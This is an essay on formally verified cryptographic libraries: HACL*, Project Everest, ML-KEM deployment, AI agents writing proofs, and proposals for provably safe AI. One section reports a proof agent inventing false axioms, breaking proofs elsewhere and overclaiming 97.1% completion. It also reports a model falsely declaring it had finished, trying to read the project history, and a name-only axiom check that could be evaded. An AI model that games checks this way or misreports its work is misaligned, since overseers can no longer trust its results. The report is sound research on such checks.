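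The code's author and three reviewers had missed this bug. Arquint found it when an attempt to prove the Go code correct kept failing. The AI agent that was helping at first assumed that the code was right, but later suggested the separate subtractions as a possible cause. At that point, Arquint and a maintainer of Go's cryptography could establish only that, at worst, the code would fail to generate a key, because later checks would reject a wrong key.

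Arquint later proved that the old code always gives the right answer, although the proof attempt had shown that its justification was false. The subtractions get out of step only when u has already reached its final value, and from then on the algorithm never uses C or D to change A. In the example, A is still 1, which is correct. Go's developers accepted a corrected version, 24% faster on average, for Go 1.28.

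The new proof covers the Go code itself, and an automated test can repeat it in about 34 seconds after every change. It still assumes that 14 small functions, such as the one that adds two long numbers, are correct, and it does not check for overflow in ordinary integers. BoringSSL's version has a weaker guarantee because its C code is handwritten, the proof covers a separate copy of the algorithm in Rocq, and nothing would alert anyone if the two stopped matching.

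### Are verified libraries safer than others?

Nobody has fairly compared HACL*'s bug rate with those of other cryptographic libraries. Bernstein cites a 2021 study by Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, which counted vulnerabilities announced between 2010 and 2020 and found 0.45 for every 1,000 lines of code added to NSS and 1.19 for OpenSSL. At the NSS rate, HACL*'s 135,000 generated lines would have had about 61 announced vulnerabilities, far more than the "several bugs" Bhargavan mentions. But only about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in the study were cryptographic, and a library like NSS also handles certificates and network messages, which are easier to attack. HACL*'s line count is also inflated, because the tools generate several versions of the same algorithm for different processors.

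The libcrux findings are no better as a measure, because Kobeissi examined that library closely and with a particular aim, and most libraries have never had such an audit. Ordinary libraries contain similar mistakes. CVELogic's *ML-DSA Signature Verification Accepts Signatures with Repeated Hint Indices* (2026) describes an error in RustCrypto, an unverified Rust library, where a developer had changed "less than" to "less than or equal". Libcrux's count bug was in the same part of ML-DSA verification, and no checked proof covered that code either.

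The evidence is better for individual routines. After nine years of heavy use, few bugs like the arithmetic errors and buffer overflows that kept turning up in OpenSSL have been publicly reported in HACL*'s verified code. That is good evidence that the proofs work for what they cover, although it comes partly from the people who wrote them. It doesn't show that switching to a verified library makes an application safer, because the new library may bring its own unverified wrappers and platform code.

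Large-scale testing has not found a difference between the two groups either. bshastry (2026) compared five ML-KEM implementations, including libcrux, mlkem-native and the one in Go's standard library, across about 181 million calls and found no disagreements. Such tests would quickly expose a wrong rounding constant in the shipped code, but they could easily miss a carry error that affects one input in 2^64.

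## How many years did the path take, and what took the time?

The path to Firefox 57 in November 2017 took from under two years to fifty, depending on where one starts counting. It was also two paths, because cryptographers worked on proving schemes secure while computer scientists worked on proving programs correct, and for decades the two groups had little to do with each other.

| Year | Security proofs | Program proofs |
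|---|---|---|
| 1967 | | Robert Floyd proves programs correct by attaching statements to their flowcharts |
| 1969 | | Tony Hoare turns the idea into rules for program text |
| 1976 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish public-key cryptography, without a security proof | |
| 1982 | Goldwasser and Micali define secure encryption and prove that a scheme meets the definition | |
| 2005 | Halevi calls for proof-checking software; Blanchet presents the future CryptoVerif | |
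| 2006 | | Xavier Leroy publishes a proof of the main part of the CompCert compiler |
| 2008 | | Microsoft researchers present Z3 |
| 2009 | | An Australian team verifies seL4, the core of an operating system |
| 2011 | EasyCrypt | First version of F* |
| 2014 | | Chen and colleagues verify one step of a Curve25519 program |
| 2016 | | Project Everest starts |
| 2017 | CryptoVerif proof for a draft of TLS 1.3 | Firefox 57 ships verified Curve25519 code |
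| 2018 | The IETF publishes TLS 1.3 | |

HACL* drew mainly on the work in the right-hand column. F* uses Z3 to check conditions in Hoare's style, and its model of memory resembles CompCert's. The work in the left-hand column helped shape TLS 1.3 instead.

### Seven ways to count

| Start | Years to Firefox 57 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Floyd's method, 1967 | 50 | From a general method for proving programs to its use in a browser's cryptography |
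| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | 41 | How long public-key cryptography existed before a browser ran verified code for it |
| First security proofs, 1982 | 35 | Very little, since the Firefox code has a different kind of proof |
| Halevi's proposal, 2005 | 12 | Also little, for the same reason |
| Curve25519, 2006 | 11 | How long this algorithm existed before a browser ran verified code for it |
| First verified Curve25519 code, 2014 | 3 | From a research result to a product |
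| Project Everest, 2016 | under 2 | From a funded team to a first release |

The 41-year figure is a poor measure of how hard the work was. Nearly half of that time had passed before browsers with encryption appeared in the mid-1990s, and for most of the remaining years hardly anyone was attempting the work.

Halevi proposed software to check security proofs, so a fairer end point for his proposal is the machine-checked proof for the TLS 1.3 draft, which also came in 2017. The interval is again 12 years, by coincidence.

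The short intervals leave out earlier work. The 2014 proof covered only one step of the Montgomery ladder, so the next three years included much more than deployment. Everest's members had been working on miTLS since about 2010 and on F* since 2011. Counting from the start of miTLS, they took about seven years to get their code into Firefox.

The number of years also depends on the end point chosen. Firefox 57 had one verified algorithm. If the end point is the first time a browser protected a whole connection with verified code, the path has no end date yet, because Firefox's AES-GCM and TLS handshake still have no such proofs.

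### Missing tools, slow machines or awkward algorithms?

The evidence is best for missing tools, which made Adam Langley give up on verifying Curve25519 code in 2014.

Project Everest faced the same gap when it chose a language in 2016. Some members had already verified whole systems in Dafny, which was more mature than F* and gave better error messages. But Dafny produced C#, and its logic assumed that memory is freed automatically, which C doesn't do. F* had recently become able to produce C. Its developers had rebuilt it in 2015 because the old version could not express the proofs they wanted. So the tools behind HACL* became available only about two years before Firefox 57.

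People could verify a single function with older tools if they put in enough labour, as Appel's handwritten proof for SHA-256 had shown. Better tools made it practical to verify a whole library.

There is little evidence that slow computers held the field back. Checking all of HACL* took about two and a half hours on a workstation in 2017. On a machine ten times slower, it would have taken about a day, which is acceptable for a finished library but very frustrating for someone still trying to fix a proof.

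Slow checking was a problem for the Everest team, but in one important case they solved it with better software. Suppose a piece of assembly copies register A into register B and then adds A to B twice. B now holds three times A, which should be trivial to prove. But early versions of Vale gave Z3 a formula about all the processor's registers, and Z3 had to work out repeatedly whether two of them were the same. Checking times rose sharply for long routines. The team then wrote an F* program that removed this unnecessary detail before Z3 received the formula, and large routines became much faster to check.

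The design of the algorithms may explain which ones got verified code first, but it does not explain why no verified code shipped before 2017. Older algorithms were not designed for simple code. Bernstein designed Curve25519, ChaCha20 and Poly1305 with fast, leak-free software in mind, and these were the first algorithms for which Firefox used verified code. But BoringSSL adopted verified arithmetic for P-256, a curve from the 1990s, at about the same time.

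Heavy optimization was a bigger obstacle in at least one case. In the OpenSSL code for AES-GCM that Everest ported, encryption runs 12 blocks ahead of authentication. One team member spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a corner case, then found an invariant that proved it right. The team later wrote a clean version that kept encryption and authentication separate, and used verified transformations to turn it into the fast version, which took a third as many lines of proof.

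### Did Heartbleed create the demand?

*Everest* (Bhargavan, Bond and colleagues, 2017), the project's early plan, justified the work by pointing to famous attacks. Heartbleed became public in 2014, and FREAK and Logjam followed in 2015. The plan also counted 54 new security advisories for TLS alone in a single year. Concern about these flaws led Google and the OpenBSD project to each start their own version of OpenSSL. Amazon wrote a new TLS library, and many firms paid into a fund for testing and auditing open-source software.

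Everest's founders say that attacks such as Heartbleed, FREAK and Logjam had raised awareness of the problem, and the timing fits. But verified Curve25519 code would not have stopped any of the three. Heartbleed was a missing length check in the code for a TLS extension, while FREAK and Logjam let attackers force connections to use old, weak keys. The attacks created demand for a safer TLS, and verified arithmetic was the first part of it that researchers could deliver.

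A more relevant warning had come in 2011, when Brumley and colleagues showed that a bug in OpenSSL's P-256 arithmetic could reveal a server's private key. No browser responded by adopting verified arithmetic. Demand may have been weak, or there may have been nothing suitable to adopt. The tools and the demand both arrived between 2014 and 2016, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

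Work on miTLS started years before Heartbleed, but the attacks probably made it easier to fund a large project and to interest engineers in the result.

### Experts and industrial partners

Few people could do this work. Barbosa and colleagues described a field that relied on "a select few cryptography experts" with rudimentary tools to vouch for its software. Verification needed an even rarer mix of skills. Proving the TLS handshake secure required knowing the TLS standard, low-level programming, the logic of F*, how to write proofs that don't break, and the cryptographic argument on paper. Nobody on the Everest team was expert in all of these, and members spent a lot of time teaching each other.

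Several of these projects also involved the same people. Bhargavan worked on miTLS, the F* curve library, HACL*, the TLS 1.3 proofs and libcrux. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and at least four of its ten authors had worked on Everest. This overlap is consistent with a shortage of experts, although researchers in any small field tend to stay in it.

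An industrial partner clearly helped with the last step. Firefox 57 came out within weeks of the conference paper on HACL*, so Mozilla's engineers must have been working with the researchers well before the paper appeared. But a partner was not enough, since Microsoft sponsored Everest and still eventually dropped the project's TLS handshake.

Integration still takes time. Nearly ten years after HACL*, Ho and colleagues name it as one of two main obstacles, because product engineers fear they will not be able to maintain code that a proof tool generated. The other is the labour and expertise that the proofs require.

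### Project Everest's plan and what came of it

Everest is better documented than most of this history. In 2015 or early 2016, four Microsoft researchers proposed it to an internal programme that supported ambitious projects for three to five years, with extra money for interns, developers and visitors. They set milestones for five years. At the start, 21 researchers and engineers at Microsoft, three at Inria and one at LRI, a laboratory near Paris, said they were interested in taking part.

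These 25 people planned to be involved to different degrees, so multiplying 25 by five years would greatly overstate the labour. But many others joined later. The team's final list has 64 people who co-authored at least one of its papers, as well as some engineers.

| Planned in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fast, verified code for all the main algorithms in TLS | Delivered, and partly adopted by Firefox, Linux and Python |
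| Verified code for reading and checking certificates | A formal model of the data format and a proof that its encoding is unambiguous, but no C code |
| TLS 1.2 and 1.3 with proofs of security | Record layer proved; handshake working but unproved |
| HTTPS, including cookies and rules about page content | Not attempted |

The team also did a lot of unplanned work, such as the record layer for QUIC. Its parser generator, EverParse, had an unexpected use in Microsoft's cloud, where since 2021 EverParse code has checked the outer headers of every message that passes through the virtual networks.

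Much of the time went into the tools. F* changed so quickly that the HACL* developers stayed on an old version in 2017 and 2018, then needed nearly a year to catch up. A library for doubly linked lists, a textbook data structure, took one person more than six months because Z3 worked poorly on programs with many pointers. The team developed a better way to reason about memory, but by then it had too much Low* code to convert. For several years, at least one person maintained the system that rebuilt and rechecked everything. The team also became less close-knit in 2020, when the pandemic ended its twice-yearly meetings in person.

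The handshake was also hard to prove secure. TLS 1.3 derives its keys in stages and adds some identifying information only at the end, so several sessions may share intermediate keys. This makes it much harder to prove that the final keys are independent. The team also tried to prove the security of the detailed C-like code in a single step, and now thinks it might have been better to relate the code to a simpler model first. A similar proof for the Rust program Bertie came only in 2025, nine years after Everest began.

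This makes Everest a more useful comparison than the long chronology. With the same tools, sponsor and public alarm about TLS, the same team got a curve function into Firefox in under two years but did not finish the handshake proof. Experts, demand and a partner therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the difficulty of the task also mattered, because a handshake is much harder to specify and verify than a curve function.

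### The second run: ML-KEM

NIST published the ML-KEM standard on 13 August 2024, and this time verified code already existed. *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada, 2024) had announced libcrux's version, based on a draft of the standard, that January.

| Date | Event | Days from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2024 | Announcement of libcrux's ML-KEM | 210 before |
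| 2 September 2024 | OpenBSD developer adds the libcrux code to OpenSSH | 20 after |
| 19 September 2024 | OpenSSH 9.9 | 37 after |
| 26 September 2024 | NSS 3.105 | 44 after |
| 29 October 2024 | Firefox 132 | 77 after |

OpenSSH, which most administrators use to log in to remote servers, made a new key exchange available by default (OpenSSH, 2024). The developer's note in OpenBSD (2024) describes the code for it as a "formally-verified implementation from libcrux". Mozilla's *NSS 3.105 release notes* list ML-KEM-768 from the same library, and Firefox 132 included that version of NSS.

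ML-KEM's eleven weeks from standard to browser and Curve25519's 11 years have different starting points. Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, went to NIST in 2017, almost seven years before Firefox 132, and NIST chose it in July 2022, 27 months before that release. It is fairer to count from the first verified code to the browser, which took about three years for Curve25519 and nine months for ML-KEM.

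Even this comparison depends on how much of the ML-KEM code had a proof when it shipped. Lib.rs' *ML-KEM* (2024) lists a July 2024 release of libcrux that its developers called formally verified. According to Rust Digger, the package had an optional feature for "Code that is not yet verified". Two of the specification errors that Symbolic Software later found date from August 2024. So products had code from a verification project within weeks, but it is not clear that the code had a complete proof.

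Several earlier causes of delay were gone by 2024. The tools existed, and Mozilla had seven years of experience with code from some of the same people. Both products needed new code for the final standard anyway, so the verified version did not have to replace working code. Verification does not seem to have delayed Firefox, since Chrome 131, the first Chrome release with the final standard, came out two weeks after the Firefox release and used Google's own code.

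Other companies took longer, or were slower to publish. Amazon reports that its engineers helped launch mlkem-native in 2024. By 2026 it was part of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC. That library is also the default for a popular TLS library in Rust, according to *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale* (Kostic, 2026).

Apple added post-quantum encryption to its library in 2024 and published proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA on 22 May 2026, 21 months after the standards came out. It does not say when the verified code first reached its devices. Apple still lacked suitable tools in 2024. Most of the existing tools and verified implementations it examined did not fit, because some could not handle its processors' assembly language and others covered only part of a program that mixes C and assembly. It therefore had a translator built between two proof tools, and it spent much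 of its effort on reusable lemmas.

Microsoft's proof came in September 2026, 25 months after the ML-KEM standard. In one passage, Ho and colleagues describe the ML-KEM code in SymCrypt as deployed, but in another they say that the SymCrypt team plans to ship it. They were verifying code that product engineers had already written.

NIST published ML-DSA on the same day as ML-KEM, but libcrux's version reached NSS only in 2026, which shows how much a head start can matter. Signatures were also less urgent. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once quantum computers exist, but can't later forge a signature in a connection that has already ended.

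### Can other fields use these numbers?

These intervals are not typical of how long verification takes to reach the public, because cryptographic arithmetic is in this history only because it succeeded. Other fields had access to Hoare's rules and Z3 for just as long, but any that never produced a widely used verified product have no interval to measure. Leaving them out makes the path look shorter and more certain than it was for people who started in 1969 or 2005.

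The second run is not an independent test either, because ML-KEM came from the same field and the fastest deployments used code from people who had worked on the first run. It shows that an experienced group can repeat its success faster, but it is little help in estimating how long a new group would need for its first success.

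## How much work does a verified implementation take, and what has AI changed?

Specialists took years to build verified cryptographic libraries such as HACL*. AI agents can now write the proofs for another algorithm in about a week, or in hours if people have already stated exactly what to prove. People still have to write or check those statements.

### The cost before AI

Including the Vale assembly, HACL* has 245,000 lines of source and 135,000 lines of generated code. Without it, Project Everest counts 212,000 lines of source for 101,000 lines of C. Protzenko and colleagues report that EverCrypt needed 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs to produce 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 lines of assembly.

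Line counts are easier to find than working hours. Bhargavan says only that researchers and PhD students wrote HACL* "over many years". *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use. The largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines, and they took dedicated teams of experts several person-years.

It is tempting to compare projects by dividing the lines of source and proof by the lines of working code.

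| Project | Source and proofs | Working code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL*, 2017 | 23,700 | 7,200 (C) | 3.3 |
| EverCrypt, 2019 | 124,000 | 43,000 (C and assembly) | 2.9 |
| HACL*, 2025 | 245,000 | 135,000 (C and assembly) | 1.8 |
| Microsoft's SymCrypt, 2026 | 237,000 | 16,700 (Rust) | 14.2 |

It is misleading to conclude from this measure that SymCrypt was about eight times as hard to verify as HACL*, partly because the first number counts different things in each project. For HACL*, it includes code as well as proofs, because many lines of F* are the program itself. For SymCrypt, whose Rust code is separate, it includes some 30,000 lines that a tool produced by translating that code.

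HACL*'s ratio is also lower because its tools generate several C versions of the same program. Noise*, a key-exchange protocol library that grew out of Everest's work, is an extreme case. Its 40,000 lines could generate more than 3 million lines of C.

Proof length also depends on the tool. A difficult step may take no lines if Z3 proves it automatically, whereas Lean proofs usually spell out more of the steps.

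### Proofs also need upkeep

When someone changes verified code, the proofs have to run again and may fail. Z3 often finds a new proof without help, for example after a programmer reorders some conditions. But its search can also fail because of changes that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable or running the same proof on a Mac instead of a Windows machine.

Project Everest cites studies that found 2 to 5% of proofs in several projects to be unstable in this way. The team believes its own rate is far lower. Its tools prove more than 600,000 conditions automatically, so even a 0.001% rate would make about six fail in a typical build, and the team sees fewer than that.

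Keeping the HACL* proofs stable took a lot of work. HACL* lets a program pass data to a hash function in pieces, and the proof for that feature broke so often that the team rewrote almost all of it, spelling out the reasoning about memory by hand. The team also stayed on a 2019 version of Z3 until 2024. When one developer's change broke another's proof, the developers had to work out who should fix it.

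Cook and colleagues reached the limits of manual work on Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions. They offered cash rewards to outside contributors, who wrote 725 proof set-ups for one of the tools in 16 months, but the number of new ones levelled off around October 2025. A conventional program that generates set-ups automatically then verified 11,970 functions. For nearly all of them, it showed only that certain errors, such as reading outside an array, cannot happen. Only 295 came with a contract, which states what a function requires and guarantees.

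### Microsoft verifies its own Rust code

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues use Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, to prove theorems about the Rust code as programmers wrote it. Engineers therefore do not have to adopt code generated by a proof tool.

The translation relies on Rust's compiler to ensure that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can use it. A function that changes a number in place then behaves like a mathematical function that takes the old number and returns the new one, so the Lean version does not need a model of memory. In HACL*, by contrast, even adding two numbers for Poly1305 requires a proof that the arrays holding them don't overlap.

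A short function, simplified from ML-KEM, shows how this works. It takes a number x below 2·3329 and computes its remainder modulo 3329:

    quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32
    x = x - quotient * 3329

Shifting right by 32 bits divides by 2^32 and drops the remainder. The constant 1,290,168 is 2^32/3329 rounded up, so the first line computes x/3329, rounded down, without a division instruction. For x = 5000, the product is 6,450,840,000, about 1.5 times 2^32, so the quotient is 1 and the answer is 5000 − 3329 = 1671.

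Rounding the constant up matters when x is 3329. The product is then 4,294,969,272, slightly more than 2^32, so the quotient is 1 and the answer is 0. If the constant were rounded down to 1,290,167, the product would be slightly less than 2^32, the quotient would be 0, and the function would wrongly return 3329.

The Lean theorem states that if x is less than 2·3329, the function finishes without an error and returns the remainder of x modulo 3329. Aeneas treats an overflow as an error, so the theorem rules out overflows too. Lean checks the first multiplication automatically, which leaves three facts to prove:

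- quotient · 3329 fits in 64 bits
- quotient · 3329 is not larger than x
- the difference is the correct remainder

A single command proves all three, and the whole proof is two lines long. Anyone proving something about a function that calls this one can use the theorem without going through this function's code again.

Most of SymCrypt is much harder to verify. One optimized version of the SHA-3 code performs hundreds of steps on 25 numbers, and the proof has to relate those steps to a standard written in terms of individual bits.

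### What the agents do

For each algorithm, people and agents first translate the published standard into Lean. Agents then write a theorem for every Rust function but leave the proofs blank, and people review the theorems about the functions that other programs call. Finally, the agents fill in the proofs. While doing so, they need a person's approval to change the specification, the assumptions or the Rust code.

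The table gives Ho and colleagues' line counts for six of the components. "Experimental" means that SymCrypt does not include the Rust code.

| Component | Text of the standard | Specification in Lean | Rust code | Proofs | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 | no |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 | no |
| AES and AES-GCM | 6,978 | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 | partly |
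| ML-DSA | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 | yes |
| FrodoKEM | 1,400 | 347 | 1,337 | 15,532 | yes |
| HPKE | 4,810 | 502 | 1,082 | 6,116 | yes |

For ML-KEM, reviewers have to compare 308 lines of specification with the standard and check the main theorems. They can leave the 25,389 lines of proof to Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step.

The team started without AI and took about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM, the transform that makes multiplying polynomials fast. By September 2026 an agent needed about a week to specify, program and verify a whole additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Not all of this speed-up comes from AI, because the team improved Aeneas over the same period, and later algorithms could reuse earlier proofs. Ho and colleagues do not try to separate these effects.

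Verifying code from scratch costs an estimated few dollars per line of Rust, so all 16,680 lines would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The cost is falling as models improve. Three models were tested on seven hard proofs, each of which would have taken a person hours. Only Claude Opus 5 finished all seven, and it was 2.8 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 60% less.

One agent proved in under an hour that a loop in ML-KEM always ends, by turning an argument two cryptographers had published in 2023 into 1,400 lines of Lean. The loop fills an array with random-looking numbers below 3329. It takes candidates from the output of SHAKE, a hash function in the SHA-3 family that can produce output of any length, and discards those that are too large. The loop would run forever if too few candidates were small enough to fill the array. However, SHAKE produces its output by repeatedly shuffling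 a fixed-size state in a reversible way, so the state must eventually return to its starting value. That value contains long runs of zeros, and zero is always an acceptable candidate, so the loop will eventually fill the array. The argument does not rule out an astronomically long wait.

### Two bugs that the proofs exposed

A program can ask SHAKE for output several times, and each request should continue where the last one stopped. SHAKE stores its state in 8-byte words. Suppose the first request is for 5 bytes and the second is for 20. The code should handle the second request in three steps:

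1. Copy the 3 bytes left in the current word to positions 0 to 2.
2. Copy two whole words to positions 3 to 18.
3. Copy one more byte to position 19.

SymCrypt's Rust code always started the second step at position 0, so it overwrote the first 3 bytes and left positions 16 to 18 unchanged. A single request for all the output worked correctly, so a simple test would not have caught the mistake. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA make repeated requests, which could trigger it.

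The agent could not complete the proof for requests that start in the middle of a word. It wrote a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers independently found the same bug by testing the code's output against that of other programs.

The other bug was more dangerous. FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM, detects tampering by encrypting the decrypted message again and comparing the result with the ciphertext it received. To avoid a timing leak, the Rust code compares the two without branching. It collects all the differing bits in a 16-bit number called diff, which is 0 only if the two match, and then computes

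    (diff − 1) >> 8

in 32-bit arithmetic, keeping the lowest 8 bits. If diff is 0, subtracting 1 wraps around to a number with all bits set, and the result is 255, meaning "equal". Any other diff should give 0. But if diff is 65,535, the result is 65,534 divided by 256 and rounded down, which is also 255. Two ciphertexts that differ in every bit position would count as equal. Shifting by 16 instead of 8 fixes this. With the bug, a tampered ciphertext could produce an answer that depends on the secret, which is what the comparison is there to prevent.

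### CryptoProver: 11.4 hours and $467

Curve25519-dalek is a Rust library that the messenger Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography. A team of three spent five months verifying it with Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs with Z3. Sun, Fong and colleagues then removed much of that proof and had an AI system, CryptoProver, write a new one (*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, 2026). CryptoProver, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Verus accepted the whole library, and the Rust code was unchanged.

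The two efforts were not the same task. People gave CryptoProver the following in advance:

- contracts for the library's public functions
- definitions of the mathematical concepts involved
- a library of facts about field arithmetic, including 48 axioms
- the list of modules to verify and the order in which to verify them

CryptoProver wrote the intermediate statements and proofs that connect the public contracts to the basic facts. Its files still contained about 5,800 lines of comments from the earlier verified version, mostly headings and documentation, though three of them described proof strategies. Sun and colleagues had also tuned the system on this same library. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked. Sun and colleagues expect a large saving in human labour, but their figures do not measure it.

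The agent wrote 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the original proof, and used about half as many lines. Of its functions, 108 had no counterpart in the original, so the agent did not simply reconstruct the old proof.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed the same task in 62.3 hours for $856.55. It also verified a ChaCha20 library that had no earlier proof, though only the portable version of the code. After people had written the specification, the verification took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

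### The 97.1% that was wrong

An earlier version of the system produced false results. It started with 1,178 unproved statements, ran for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452, and reported that it had finished 97.1% of the library's verification. A manual audit then found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and that another five broke proofs in other modules.

Ten of the 11 axioms were false. One concerned Ristretto, a way of encoding curve points as bytes. Under this axiom, any bytes were the correct encoding of any point. That makes it trivial to prove the encoding function correct, even if the function returns random bytes.

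The agent's prompt prohibited adding axioms or breaking other modules, but no program enforced those two rules. A program did enforce a third rule, against changing the statement being proved, and the agent never got around it in 451 rounds of work. The false axioms that Sun and colleagues traced all came from long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier output. In new sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been capable of doing the work without false axioms.

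Sun and colleagues therefore turned the rules into eight automatic checks, which run after each round.

| Check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Unproved statements | A round that does not reduce their number |
| Axioms | Any new axiom |
| Specifications | Any change to the statement under proof |
| Other modules | An edit that breaks a proof elsewhere |
| Tools | Changes to the verifier or to the checks |
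| Version history | Commands that could retrieve the original proof |
| Protected files | Any edit to them |
| Shortcuts | Commands that make Verus accept a claim without proof |

The check for new axioms examines only their names, so an agent could pass it by changing an existing axiom but keeping its name. In the main experiment, the check on protected files prevented this. Agents may still be able to cheat in other ways, because Sun and colleagues designed the checks around the kinds of cheating they knew about.

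At first the agent was also not allowed to correct its own intermediate statements. One run got stuck with 47 statements unproved, at least two of which were false. One of these was false for the number p + 1, where p is the prime. That number equals 1 modulo p but is outside the normal range from 0 to p − 1, and the agent had left out the requirement that numbers be in that range. The later version could fix such mistakes, as long as the public contracts stayed the same.

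Sun and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the same task without the checks, the search tools or the program that organizes the work. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but the library still had five compiler errors and two failed proofs. The experiment's isolation also blocked the agent's 38 attempts to look through the project's history and five attempts to download material.

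### What is still expensive

Proofs now take little work when a program can check them and people have already specified the statement to prove. How far such proofs can be trusted depends partly on the checker. Lean's kernel is small, although Ho and colleagues also trust some compiled code that speeds up certain proofs. Verus and Z3 are much larger. Over the years, Project Everest found 26 bugs in F* that could have let it accept a false claim. The team was not very worried, because most of the bugs appear only in strange programs that people rarely write. An AI agent that tries thousands of unusual proofs might be more likely to trigger one.

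Proofs written by AI agents may also be harder to maintain. CryptoProver's agents tend to give Z3 one large problem where a person would write several small steps. In one comparison, an agent's proof used Z3's least predictable kind of arithmetic reasoning 409 times, while the human-written proof used it 92 times. Such proofs are harder to read, and Everest's experience suggests they are more likely to break. Agents may be able to repair them, as they already do for SymCrypt when the code or the tools change. Sun and colleagues consider it an open question whether people can maintain the proofs as the library develops.

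Specifications still need human judgment. Making proofs easier to write does not prevent errors like the wrong rounding constant in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM. Agents can draft specifications, and Ho and colleagues run theirs on official test cases. They also prove general properties of them, such as that ML-KEM's fast transform multiplies polynomials correctly and that decryption fails as rarely as stated in the standard. But they still rely on experts to compare each specification with the standard. Cook and colleagues had language models turn programmers' safety comments into contracts, and found that people had to review every contract before using it.

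To verify fast code, a tool also needs a description of every processor instruction the code uses. Ho and colleagues described 133 operations, mostly by copying the manufacturers' manuals line by line into simple Rust programs, which they compared with real processors. For 11 operations they wrote axioms instead. Rust's standard library needs many more descriptions. Cook and colleagues list 721 vector instructions that don't have one.

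Neither AI project proves that its code is free of timing leaks. Microsoft tests the compiled SymCrypt code for such leaks, and CryptoProver's contracts do not mention them. The new proofs therefore guarantee less about timing than the 2017 proofs for HACL*, where F* rejected code that branched on a secret.

Ho and colleagues name Windows and Azure Linux as users of their code, and Sun and colleagues name Signal and Shadowsocks, a tool for bypassing internet censorship. Neither paper names a browser. The Curve25519 code that Firefox and Chrome adopted in 2017 was written before AI agents could do this kind of work.

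## What does this history imply for verified guarantees about AI systems?

Some researchers want AI systems to come with machine-checked guarantees too, and they expect AI agents, which now write proofs cheaply, to do most of the work of producing them. Whether the history of cryptographic code supports this plan depends on what they want to prove. Proving that a firewall around an AI model works correctly is fairly similar to verifying the cryptographic code in Firefox, but proving that the model will never hurt anyone is very different.

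### Proofs before actions

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their plan in *Provably safe systems* on the claims that even a superhuman AI cannot prove a false theorem and that people can check proofs on cheap, reliable hardware. They want AI to discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary programs, and attach a proof that each program meets its specification. Chips and operating systems would run only programs with valid proofs. These programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy" for easy verification. People would decide on the specifications with help from AI.

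They apply this to a scenario in which terrorists want to make and spread a virus. The design software would not output a molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans. Data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI, DNA synthesis machines would require a proof for each order, and drones would not take off without one. The terrorists would have to get past all of these checks.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three components:

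- a world model, which predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model

For DNA synthesis, the world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease, and the specification would set a limit on the risk. The verifier would have to show that each requested sequence stays below that limit, but nobody would need to understand how the AI came up with the sequence.

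Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers puts automated red-teaming at level 4 and a proven limit on the probability of failure at level 9, and they want at least level 8. By this measure the HACL* proofs reach level 9, but their specification is only at level 3 of 7 on the scale for specifications, the level for handwritten rules about limited properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything that people might want in every situation.

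The guarantee also depends on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a plan with n steps is safe, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The plan then stays safe with a probability of at least

    (1 − ε)^n

For 10,000 steps, this is 99% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in 10,000, although the proof is equally correct in both cases.

### ARIA turned to cybersecurity

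The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine UK teams would develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

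That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have trained AI models for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He added that much of what the money was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants.

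ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though the existing projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme, which ends in late 2027, now builds general tools for AI-assisted proofs and applies them first to cybersecurity.

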